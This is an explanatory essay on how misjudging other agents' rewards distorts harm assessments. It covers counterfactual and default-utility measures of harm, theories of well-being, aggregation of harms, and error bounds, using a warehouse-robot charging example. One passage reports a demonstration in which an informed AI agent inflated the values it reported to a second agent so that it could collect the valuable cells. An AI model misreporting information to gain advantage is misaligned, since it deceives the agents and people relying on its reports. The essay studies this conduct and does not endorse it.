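# How mistakes about other agents' rewards distort assessments of harm

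## True rewards, perceived rewards and harm

Assessing harm means working out how much worse off an agent's action leaves others. This depends on how much they value what they lose, which the agent usually cannot observe and has to estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the harm assessment is wrong too. An agent trying to avoid harm can then hurt others badly, or give up a lot to prevent a loss that nobody would have minded.

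In economics and computer science, an *agent* is anything that chooses among actions based on what it expects to happen. It can be a person, a company, a robot or a program built on a language model. An *action* is one of the options open to the agent, and an *outcome* is the state of affairs that results. The *reward* of an outcome is a number for how good it is for a particular agent, so the same outcome can have very different rewards for different agents. Game theorists call this number a payoff or utility. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes a payoff as a function that assigns each player a number for every combination of actions the players might take.

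Agent j's *true reward*, u_j, is what an outcome is actually worth to j, and the *perceived reward*, û_j, is another agent's estimate of u_j. We write u_j(a) for j's true reward from the outcome of action a. True rewards are mostly private. Researchers who train groups of artificial agents often give each agent the others' rewards, so û_j equals u_j and no mistakes arise. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that this information is rarely available outside a simulation. Self-driving cars from different manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

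The *perception gap* is the difference û_j − u_j. The term comes from *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), which studies how people misjudge rare disasters. It compares the true reward of each situation and action with the reward a person perceives, and bounds the largest absolute difference by a number ε. The paper considers a single decision-maker who misjudges their own rewards. When the rewards are another agent's, it helps to keep the sign, because a positive gap means that the outcome looks better for j than it is, and a negative gap means that it looks worse.

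Harm also needs something to compare with. Call the alternative action a0 the *baseline*. In its simplest form, the harm that action a does to agent j is

h_j(a) = max(0, u_j(a0) − u_j(a)).

The harm to j is what j would have had under the baseline minus what j gets. If the difference is negative, j has gained and the harm is zero. Philosophers call the underlying idea the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. There are rival definitions, some prompted by cases that this comparison handles badly.

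Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use nearly the same formula for AI systems. They score each outcome 0 or 1 and average the harm over whatever the system is unsure about. They compute this harm using the system's own model of the world, which may be inaccurate. The result is *perceived harm*, the harm of an action according to the agent about to take it. In the notation above, û_j replaces u_j.

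### The charging dock

Two warehouse robots, A and B, share a charging dock. The next slot is B's, but A can take it. If A does, A gains 5 because the extra charge lets it fit in another job, and B loses 10 because its battery is nearly flat and it will stop in the middle of its shift. A has a larger battery and would lose only 2 if it missed a slot of its own. One unit stands for the same amount of work for either robot, so the numbers are comparable, which rewards seldom are outside an example.

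If we set B's reward to 0 in the baseline, where A leaves the slot alone, then u_B(a0) = 0 and u_B(a) = −10, where a is taking the slot. The harm is 10. If A assumes that B would lose what A itself would lose, then û_B(a) = −2, the perception gap is −2 − (−10) = 8, and the perceived harm is 2. If A also counts B's loss as heavily as its own gain, it compares its gain of 5 with the perceived harm of 2 and takes the slot. It would have left the slot alone if it had used the true harm of 10.

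A has B's preferences in the right order here, since it knows that B would rather keep the slot. Knowing the right order can be enough for a decision about oneself. Lee and colleagues prove that in a one-step decision, distorting one's own rewards without changing their order leaves the best choice unchanged. But the right order is no longer enough when A weighs B's loss against its own gain, because the choice then depends on the size of the loss.

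Language models already face choices much like this one. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, run jobs on a shared computing queue with just enough capacity to finish before a deadline. A second agent then arrived that could make no progress unless the first paused or cancelled some of its own jobs. Grok 4.3 gave up places most readily, with a gap of 17 percentage points between it and the least willing model. These results don't show what a place in the queue was truly worth to the second agent. Cassel and colleagues say that they cannot be certain what is good or bad for a model, and that they borrowed human notions of welfare to run the test. The dock example simply assumes that B's loss is 10, but a real agent's loss has to be worked out, and for some agents it is debatable whether any such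 number exists.

### Why A takes the slot

Suppose A takes the slot and B stops mid-shift. A may have lacked the evidence about B's battery, misread it, or judged the loss correctly but given it little weight. These explanations can look alike from outside. To see how, suppose A scores the action as its own gain minus w times the perceived harm, and takes the slot whenever the score is above zero. The weight w is A's *harm aversion*.

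| A's situation | Perceived harm to B | w | Score: 5 − w × perceived harm | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate, full weight | 10 | 1 | −5 | leaves the slot |
| No evidence about B's battery | 2 | 1 | 3 | takes the slot |
| Evidence available, but misread | 2 | 1 | 3 | takes the slot |
| Correct estimate, low weight | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | takes the slot |

All three faulty versions of A take the slot, and by the same margin.

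Missing evidence is a case of *information asymmetry*, in which one agent knows something relevant that another does not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a used car, which comes from the economist George Akerlof. The seller knows the car's condition, but the buyer cannot trust the seller's word, so a good car may go unsold. Similarly, an agent often does not know how much the other side values a possible agreement. Better communication does not automatically solve this, because an agent that knows more has a reason to protect its advantage.

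*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a small demonstration with AI agents. One agent knew the true values of the cells on a map and reported them to a second agent, which chose first and could not check the reports. The informed agent inflated some of the values, the second agent went for the inflated cells, and the informed agent collected the valuable cells in the next round. The incentives rewarded individual advantage as well as joint performance, so the informed agent gained by misreporting.

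When A has no evidence about the other agent's rewards, its own loss of 2 may be its best guess at the other agent's loss, so guessing this way is not necessarily bad reasoning. The guess becomes *projection* when A relies on its own case more than the evidence supports, which experiments can test for.

Suppose instead that A has B's battery log and still estimates the loss at 2. That is a cognitive *empathy failure*. Mohamed and colleagues borrow from psychology the distinction between cognitive empathy, which is estimating how another is doing, and motivational empathy, which is the drive to care about the other's welfare and act on it. Zaki and Cikara's (2015) review of empathy failures in people includes an example of misreading others' emotions. People who looked at pictures of Hurricane Katrina's victims attributed fewer complex emotions, such as anguish, to victims of another race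 than to victims of their own. The fewer they attributed to victims of another race, the less they intended to volunteer for the relief effort.

In a *motivational* failure, the estimate is right but the concern is missing. Zaki and Cikara mention people with psychopathy, who can report what others feel without sharing those feelings, and professional helpers who still understand their clients after years of work but find it harder to feel for them.

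Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built the two capacities separately into simulated agents. The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One component predicted the partner's next move. A separate parameter, λ, set how much the partner's expected outcome counted, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (only the partner's outcome counted). With λ at 0, adding a learned model of the partner did not materially increase cooperation. So a better estimate of B's loss will not change what A does if A gives that loss no weight. Cooperation lasted when both agents had a high enough λ, but when only one had a high λ, the other exploited it.

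The weight that existing systems give to a partner is harder to measure. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, inferred it from choices in a foraging game. Each agent in a pair chose one of nine locations, with a higher risk of attack by a predator at richer locations. The pair ended up midway between the two choices and shared the result. The best-fitting weight on the partner's outcome averaged 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for people playing the same game. It was zero or negative for 42% of the agents. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, with attitudes to risk written into their prompts, so the result is weak evidence about AI systems in general. The fitted weight can also reflect an agent's mistaken beliefs about its partner, so some of what looks like low concern may be misjudgement.

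The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A robot that lacks evidence needs the battery log, and one that misreads the log needs a better model of B. If it reads the log correctly and takes the slot anyway, someone has to change its objective. Zaki and Cikara make the same argument about people. Exercises in taking another's perspective can help those who misunderstand each other, but are unlikely to help enemies who understand each other well. Clinicians also have to tell these causes apart, because difficulty reading emotions can produce similar behaviour to a lack of motivation. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, patients with injuries to a frontal region of the brain seemed about as motivated to empathise as other people, so their difficulty may lie in reading emotions accurately.

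Giving A the log, asking for its estimate and watching what it does may not be enough to tell the cases apart when A is a language model. In another test, Cassel and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 decide whether to give resources to a peer, and varied the peer's actual model and its label independently. GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 received resources 51% of the time, while Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 received them 15% of the time. The label had a robust effect, but they detected no effect of the actual model. Claude rated the two models about equally capable and seldom mentioned the peer's identity in its stated reasons. The label may have changed how much Claude thought the peer stood to lose or how much Claude cared, and its choices and explanations are consistent with either.

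### The fields involved and the order of the task

Several fields have studied parts of this problem, mostly without reference to one another. Philosophers and specialists in causal inference have worked on what harm is. Game theorists distinguish complete information, where players can observe each other's payoffs, from incomplete information, where they cannot. Hypergame theory covers players who act on different and possibly mistaken versions of the same conflict. Researchers in mechanism design look for rules under which agents benefit from revealing what they know. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Psychologists have studied how well people understand one another and when they care.

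The psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators developed the theory of dyadic morality, which offers an account of why observers disagree about harm. According to the theory, people judge an act by how intentional the agent seems, how vulnerable the victim seems, and how far the act seems to have caused the damage. Varshney (2026) expresses the theory as equations in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*. In these equations, everyone combines the three judgements in the same way, so disagreement comes from different perceptions of the agent, the victim and the cause. If an observer perceives no capacity for suffering in the victim, the wrongness is zero however great the damage, which is why nobody condemns a person for breaking a rock. Two people could therefore watch A take the slot, agree on every physical fact, and still disagree about whether A had done anything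 wrong, because only one of them thought B could be harmed.

A first needs a measure of harm and a baseline to make sense of any of the numbers. If the slot had been open to whoever arrived first, for example, the harm to B might have been zero. A can then work out how far an error of a given size, such as the gap of 8, shifts the assessment. The effects of an error can spread beyond A's own choice, because B will respond to what A does, possibly on a mistaken idea of what A wants. Next, A can watch B and infer what B values, but B also makes mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that anyone who assumes an agent maximises its reward perfectly will mistake its blunders for preferences. The resulting estimate may still be influenced too much by A's own loss of 2, so A should test for projection. A will still have some doubt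 after these steps, and has to choose an action anyway. A can also ask B, but should do so last, because A needs the earlier steps to judge the answer and a robot that wants to keep its slot has a reason to report a loss larger than 10.

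## Choosing a measure of harm and a baseline

The harm to B came to 10 because we compared its outcome with one in which A leaves the slot alone. That comparison follows the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes the account precise by comparing what happened with the closest possible world in which the event does not occur. Roughly, that world differs from ours no more than the event's absence requires.

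*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses stories about Batman to illustrate two well-known problems with the account. In one, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the account Batman harms him, although intuitively Batman only fails to benefit him. In the other, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so under the account the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

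Both problems can arise at the dock. If B never had a claim to the slot, A taking it looks more like failing to do B a favour than harming B. If a third robot, C, would have taken the slot a moment later, B would have stopped mid-shift whatever A did, so the harm from A's action drops to zero.

Some philosophers respond by changing the comparison. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that it is more plausible to compare people with how they were before than with how they would have been. Other accounts make no comparison and treat being badly off as a harm in itself. Alastair Norcross holds that talk of harm depends on context, and that in essence no act really harms anyone. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. An assessor can leave that dispute open by always stating the comparison along with the number.

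### Harm measured from a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) adapted the account for algorithms that make decisions. The assessor imagines that the agent took a specified *default action*, written ā, instead of imagining that the event never happened. The default might be a placebo for a medicine, or standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision.

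The comparison needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors, such as a patient's genes. Once the background factors are fixed, the model gives both the outcome y of the action and the outcome y\* that the default would have had for the same person. For that person, the harm formula from the dock example becomes

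h = max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)),

where U is the utility function of the person affected. An agent that has not yet acted doesn't know the background factors, so it averages h over them. The result is the *expected counterfactual harm*, E[h].

It matters that the formula sets negative differences to zero before the averaging. Suppose a drug saves three patients and kills a fourth who would have recovered without it. The patients gain on average, but the drug has still done harm, because the three gains cannot cancel the fourth patient's loss. The gains go into a separate quantity, the expected benefit E[b], and Richens and colleagues prove that

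E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b] − E[h].

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty and have it choose the action with the highest

E[U] − λE[h].

λ is their measure of harm aversion. When λ is above zero, the agent gives up some expected utility to avoid harm, and it accepts one more unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. The weight w from the dock example equals 1 + λ if U is the sum of the two robots' rewards, because U already counts B's loss of 10 once.

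To handle preemption, they add a version of the definition that follows only some causal paths. At the dock, we would hold C's actual behaviour fixed, so C does not take the slot. B would then have charged if A had stayed away, so the harm is 10 again.

### Harm measured from a default utility

Beckers and colleagues instead set a *default utility* d and count harm only when the outcome's utility falls below it. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is the utility of having none, and Batman does not harm him by keeping them. If Robin were Batman's caddie and had received new clubs every season, the default would be the utility of having the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in countries where waiters don't expect one.

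Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a paper they expanded in 2026, attach amounts to this idea. Their *causal utility model* consists of a causal model, a variable for the outcome, a utility function u and a default utility d. Suppose that an action caused the outcome o rather than another outcome o′. The harm relative to o′ is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and the harm of the action is the largest value this takes over the alternatives. If the action did not cause the outcome, the harm is zero. The minimum limits harm in two ways. Missing out on something above the default does no harm, and neither does missing out on something that no alternative could have delivered. For example, suppose that the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20, that the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and that Alice has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $1, the harm is min(0.2,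 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04.

At the dock, u(o) is −10 and u(o′) is 0. If B has booked the slot, d is 0 and the harm is 10. If the warehouse promises B only enough charge to get back to its bay, and B would value that at −4, the harm is 6. If the slot goes to whoever arrives first, we might set d at −10, and A does no harm.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. Under a simple *but-for* test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues instead use Halpern's definition of *actual causation*, which lets us hold some facts fixed while we imagine the alternative. Batman was already dead, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

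The default can change which option looks least harmful. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either restores full health, worth 1, or kills the patient with probability p below 0.5. With full health as the default, surgery is less harmful. But if the patient is used to life on medication, 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication then does no harm, and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p.

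### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Both groups apply their definitions to an example that Richens and colleagues introduced. Half the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients recover with either treatment, yet doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

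Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so it harms no one. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10%.

Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every other option, and find that treatment 1 causes the deaths of 16% of patients and treatment 2 causes the deaths of 20%. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of the patients who die after treatment 1, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The remaining 4% would have died under any option, and treatment 1 did not cause their deaths. Treatment 2 kills its 20% before the disease can, just as the heart attack killed before the cannonball could. It therefore causes all those deaths, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed. These figures assume that surviving untreated, responding to treatment 1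 and reacting badly to treatment 2 are independent.

| Compared with | Test of causation | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment only (Richens and colleagues) | But-for | 0% | 10% |
| No treatment only | Actual causation | 0% | 20% |
| Every other option | But-for | 16% | 16% |
| Every other option (Beckers and colleagues) | Actual causation | 16% | 20% |

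The unlabelled rows use the same probabilities and show what each assumption contributes. If we compare with every option but keep the but-for test, the treatments tie at 16%, so harm gives no reason for the doctors' preference. Beckers and colleagues account for the preference only through their test of causation, and the entire 4-point difference comes from patients whom no option would have saved. Their default utility, which they set at the utility of being cured, matters less here. Any default above the utility of death gives the same percentages and changes only how much each death counts.

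Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so treating nobody would be preferable to treatment 2. That would follow if the hospital cared only about minimising harm, but the objective E[U] − λE[h] also includes survival. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treating nobody scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treating nobody scores higher only if λ is above 3.

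Another of their objections concerns a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient. But if the default action is to follow the guidelines, the measured harm is zero, because the doctor did exactly that. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, not a judgment about what the doctor should have done. To assess the drug's own effects, one can compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection, but it leaves assessors free to pick a comparison that suits them. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default action, and Beckers and colleagues give none for choosing a default utility.

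Richens and colleagues in turn reject the 16% figure for treatment 1. It compares each patient's outcome with the best option for that patient, which a doctor usually can't know in advance. If a drug works less well than a rival for some patients, people normally call it less effective for those patients, and harmful only if it leaves them worse off than no treatment would. Richens and colleagues also describe a case in which Bob has $1, Alice steals some of it, and Eve then gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with his original $1, so if that is the default, Alice did not harm him. To count the theft as harm, we would have to set the default above anything Bob ever had.

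A default action seems to be the better baseline when the question is what an action changed, while a default utility seems better when the question is what someone could fairly expect. Both questions apply to the dock example because B had booked the slot.

### Evidence about what would have happened

Outcome data alone cannot show how many patients a treatment harms, because no patient can be observed both with and without it. In a randomised trial, 50% of untreated patients would survive, compared with 80% of patients on either treatment. For each treatment, these results are compatible with any harm rate from 0% to 20%, measured against no treatment. Establishing that the two treatments' harm rates are 0% and 10% requires knowledge of how each treatment works.

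Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, recommend avoiding such comparisons within a single person. They favour *interventionist harm*, which exists when average utility under an option is lower than under the standard of care. Trials can measure those averages. By this standard, neither treatment is harmful compared with no treatment, and the two have the same average utility. The measure can therefore reflect the doctors' preference only if the utilities distinguish a death caused by treatment from a death caused by disease.

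They also show that ranking options by how many people they leave worse off can produce a cycle. In their hypothetical tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at most half the patients worse off than no treatment does, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones do. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment does.

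This happens partly because the count ignores how much each patient gains or loses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the *harm rate*, which is the proportion of people an action leaves worse off, from the *harm value*, which is the expected loss. The baseline also changes from one comparison to the next. If an assessor measures every option against the same baseline, each option gets a single number, and a ranking by those numbers cannot be circular.

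Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022), Peet and Pitcovski argue that if physical processes involve chance, the standard approach to counterfactuals implies that the value of any event could range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. A structural causal model avoids this problem by assuming that there is exactly one alternative outcome once its background factors are fixed, so the resulting harm is definite only relative to that model.

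### The utility function is an input

Both definitions take the affected party's utility function as given. Richens and colleagues mention that an agent might be entirely unaware of a person's preferences, but they still compute harm from the person's actual utility. Beckers and colleagues assume that the model comes with a utility function and a default. They usually use the utility function of the agent who suffers the harm, but they allow others. For instance, they might use a parent's idea of what is good for a child to decide whether the parent harms the child by refusing it ice cream. Bellot and colleagues define perceived harm in a way that allows for a mistaken model of the world, but they also treat utility as fixed.

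So neither definition helps when A misjudges B's loss, because neither calculation reveals the mistake. As at the dock, getting the order of outcomes right is not enough. Sawant and Stensrud gave their tuberculosis outcomes two sets of utilities, both running in the same order from death to full cure. With one set, strong antibiotics had the highest average utility, followed by weak antibiotics and then no treatment. The other set reversed that ranking. Working out how far an error of a given size shifts a harm assessment is a separate calculation, which assumes that a correct utility exists.

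### What counts as a true reward

Suppose a storage company accidentally destroys a box that a customer left with it. The customer wanted the contents kept, but never asks for the box back and never learns that it was destroyed. Whether the company has harmed the customer depends on what a true reward measures.

If it measures preference satisfaction, the company has done harm, because the customer wanted something that did not happen. If it measures the quality of experience, there is no harm, because the customer's experiences are the same as they would have been. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* draws this contrast between two kinds of utilitarian. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who counts preferences, holds that an unfulfilled desire can harm someone who never finds out it was unfulfilled, while a classical utilitarian holds that it cannot. They agree about a very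 wide range of other cases, because people usually notice when they don't get what they want.

Third, it might measure interests. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg describes harm as the invasion of an interest, including *welfare interests*, which are interests in the means a person needs for whatever else they want to achieve. If the box held the customer's only proof of insurance, destroying it would set back a welfare interest, even if the customer had forgotten the box and so had no current preference about it to frustrate.

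The choice of measure determines what counts as a perception gap. Suppose the loss is 6 when measured by the customer's preferences, and the company estimates it at 0. The gap is 6 if true reward means preference satisfaction, but 0 if it means experience. Two assessors who agree on every fact about the box could therefore disagree about whether the company misjudged the loss.

There are serious arguments for each option. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* defends the principle that something can harm a being only if it affects how the being's experience feels. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give users any experiences they liked while they believed the events were real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* nevertheless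 warns against dismissing hedonism because of this example alone.

Economists turned to preferences largely because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices can reveal preferences. But preferences can be a poor guide to what is good for someone. The encyclopedia describes an orphan who has grown up in a monastery and is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those lives would be like, so he chooses to stay, although he might be better off leaving. One remedy is to count only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, but nobody can observe those directly.

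An agent that learns about others by watching their choices is estimating their preferences, so true reward in that setting most naturally means preference satisfaction. The resulting harm figure should not be read as a measure of suffering. For a robot, frustrated preferences and suffering could differ completely. B would choose to keep the slot and needs the charge for any job it does, but if B has no experiences, losing the slot does not harm it on the experience view. Any harm would fall on the people relying on its work.

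The definition of harm doesn't settle this choice. Philosophers have often seen the counterfactual account's neutrality between theories of well-being as an advantage. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is illusory, and traces the golf-club and cannonball problems to the account's failure to allow for the ideas about well-being that people bring to such cases.

### Adding harms across agents

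Most actions affect more than one other agent. We can add up the individual harms to get a total, but Beckers and colleagues point out that this treats a harm of 1 to one person as equal to a harm of 1 to another. In the dock example, we assumed a common unit of work. Without such an assumption, we could multiply all of B's rewards by ten. B would make the same choices, but the harm to it would rise from 10 to 100 and could dominate the total. Behaviour alone does not determine a common scale, so we need other grounds for choosing one.

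Even with a common scale, a total doesn't show who bears the harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, for a total of 1,000 units. Under one policy the victims are random, and under the other they all belong to one disadvantaged group. Similarly, a policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, but people find it more troubling to single out a victim.

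Their tentative solution is to list in advance the groups that a policy should not burden disproportionately. The assessor adds up the individual harms, then adds a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than a margin β. If the 1,000 victims all belong to a group of 5,000, the group's average harm is 0.2 and the population's is 0.01, so the penalty applies whenever β is below 0.19. The assessor still has to choose α, β and the list of groups, and the penalty doesn't protect groups missing from the list.

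Adding harms also gives different answers from adding utilities. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Five lives outweigh one in a sum of utilities. But if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by while leaving him alone harms nobody, so a sum of harms favours leaving him alone, as most people would. Adding harms does less well when the harms are small. Enough headaches would add up to more than a death, and Norcross claims that most people would reject that conclusion however many headaches there were.

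### What to record before calculating

An assessor who chooses the baseline or the scale after seeing the results can produce almost any figure. The assessor should therefore record both choices before starting the calculation. The record for the dock could look like this.

| Choice | Entry for the dock |
|---|---|
| Whose losses count | B's |
| What a reward measures | The work B gets done, not its experience |
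| Source of the utility figures | Stipulated; in practice, A's estimate and the evidence for it |
| Common scale | One unit is the same amount of work for either robot |
| Available actions | Take the slot or leave it |
| Baseline | A leaves the slot, which B has booked (default utility 0) |
| Test of causation | But-for, holding other robots' behaviour as it actually was |
| Quantity reported | Expected size of the loss, not the chance of a loss |
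| Harm aversion | λ = 0, so B's loss counts as much as A's gain |
| Rule for adding harms | None needed for one affected robot; otherwise a sum, with any protected groups listed |

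## Working out how errors about rewards change the harm assessment

In practice, the rewards in the record for the dock would be A's estimates, and any errors in them would carry over into the harm figure. We derive the bounds on harm errors here from the definitions of harm and the perception gap. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) uses the same argument for a different purpose.

### How far the harm figure can move

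Suppose A's estimate of j's reward is within ε of the truth for every outcome x, including the baseline:

|û_j(x) − u_j(x)| ≤ ε.

If g_j(x) stands for the perception gap û_j(x) − u_j(x), the loss that A perceives is

û_j(a0) − û_j(a) = [u_j(a0) − u_j(a)] + [g_j(a0) − g_j(a)].

The first bracket is the true loss and the second is the error. Both gaps lie between −ε and ε, so the error is at most 2ε. Harm sets negative losses to zero, but this can only bring two numbers closer together. If ĥ_j is the perceived harm, then

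|ĥ_j(a) − h_j(a)| ≤ 2ε.

The bound is 2ε because A has to estimate two rewards, and each estimate can be off by up to ε. In the worst case, A overestimates what j would have had by ε and underestimates what j gets by ε. If A knows the baseline reward exactly, the error is at most ε. In the dock example, A is right about the baseline reward and off by 8 on the reward for the lost slot, so the harm figure is also off by 8.

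The bound also holds for the measure that Beckers and colleagues propose, provided the assessor fixes the default utility in advance, because taking minimums and maximums doesn't enlarge errors either. But the bound covers only errors about rewards, so any error A makes about what would have happened, such as whether C would have taken the slot, is additional.

### Offsets cancel, but scale errors do not

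An error that is the same for every outcome has no effect on harm. If A rates everything that could happen to B 100 units too low, it puts the baseline at −100 and the lost slot at −110, and the harm is still 10. In general, if û_j = u_j + c for a constant c, then ĥ_j = h_j. So the size of the gap matters less than its *spread*, which is its highest value minus its lowest. The error in the estimated harm cannot exceed the spread, and 2ε is the largest spread possible when every gap lies between −ε and ε.

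A scale error does matter, because if û_j = k·u_j for some positive k, then ĥ_j = k·h_j. A's original guess of −2 for a reward of −10 is a scale error with k = 0.2. An agent that estimates the harm at a fifth of its true size and gives it full weight behaves exactly like one that estimates the harm correctly and gives it a fifth of the weight. This is why misreading the battery log and caring too little about B led to the same score of 3.

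Standard methods for comparing reward functions, such as *STARC* metrics, can miss this kind of error because they are designed to remove differences in scale. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that these metrics divide each reward function by its overall size and then measure the distance between the results. A distance near 0 means that the two functions rank policies (rules for choosing actions) in nearly the same order, and a distance near 1 means nearly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. *STARC* (2023) proves that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on an agent's worst-case loss from pursuing one function when the other is correct.

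That works well for an agent that pursues a single reward function, because its choices don't depend on the function's scale. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses a similar method to score how well a machine's preferences match the preferences of the person it acts for. The score is 1 minus half the distance between their utility functions, after subtracting a constant from each and dividing by the size of what remains. A's estimate of B's rewards, 0 and −2, would get a perfect score of 1 against the true rewards of 0 and −10. A could therefore make this choice correctly on B's behalf, but it would still take B's slot when weighing B's loss against its own gain. To check a harm assessment, an evaluator needs to measure the errors in the same units as the agent's own gains.

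### What it costs to act on the estimates

Suppose agent i chooses the action with the highest value of

V(a) = u_i(a) − λ Σ h_j(a),

which is its own reward minus λ times the total harm to n others. From here on, λ plays the role that w played at the dock, so the λ of 0 in the record for the dock becomes a λ of 1.

An agent that has only estimates maximises V̂, which uses the perceived harms. Each harm is out by at most 2ε, so V̂ is within 2λnε of V for every action. Let a\* be the action that is truly best and â the action that looks best. At worst, V̂ is too low by 2λnε for a\* and too high by 2λnε for â, so

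V(a\*) − V(â) ≤ 4λnε.

We can halve this bound. The agent overstates one harm by 2ε only if it rates j's baseline reward ε too high, and understates another by 2ε only if it rates the same baseline ε too low. It can't do both, so the maximum loss is 2λnε. More precisely, the loss is at most λ times the sum of the spreads, one for each of the n other agents.

An agent that knows its ε can use the bound to check a decision. If the action that looks best leads every other by more than 2λnε on the agent's own estimates, it is the best. At the dock, A estimated that taking the slot was better by 3 than leaving it, but with an ε of 8, the lead would have to be more than 16 for the bound to confirm that choice.

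The bound has an important limitation, which is that it measures loss by the agent's own objective. If λ is tiny, the bound is tiny too, however much others suffer. Rearranging it shows how much more harm â can do than a\*:

extra harm ≤ [u_i(â) − u_i(a\*)]/λ + 2nε.

The first term comes from the agent's willingness to trade harm for its own gain, and better estimates of other agents' rewards don't reduce it. The second term comes from misjudging those rewards.

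A small loss in an agent's objective can also accompany a large difference in harm. Richens and colleagues used a model of how symptoms respond to different doses of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug. They found that a lower dose was 98% as effective as the dose that reduced symptoms most, and did 90% less expected harm. An error that shifts the choice between such doses would hardly show in patients' average improvement.

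### The same bound for delegated choices

Perrier asks when markets still serve people's interests if AI systems make decisions for them. One example is a purchasing agent that has learned its owner's tastes from noisy feedback. Let W(z) be the owner's welfare from a bundle of goods z, and U(z) the objective that the agent maximises. The difference D(z) = U(z) − W(z) is the *divergence*. If z\* is the best bundle for the owner and ẑ is the one the agent picks, then U(ẑ) ≥ U(z\*). Replacing U with W + D gives

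W(z\*) − W(ẑ) ≤ D(ẑ) − D(z\*) ≤ 2 sup|D|,

where sup|D| is the largest divergence, in either direction, among the bundles the owner can afford.

For example, suppose the owner's welfare would be 8 with one supplier and 6 with another, but the agent scores them 7 and 7.5. The agent picks the second supplier, so the owner loses 2. The divergences are −1 and 1.5, so the middle expression is 2.5 and the one on the right is 3.

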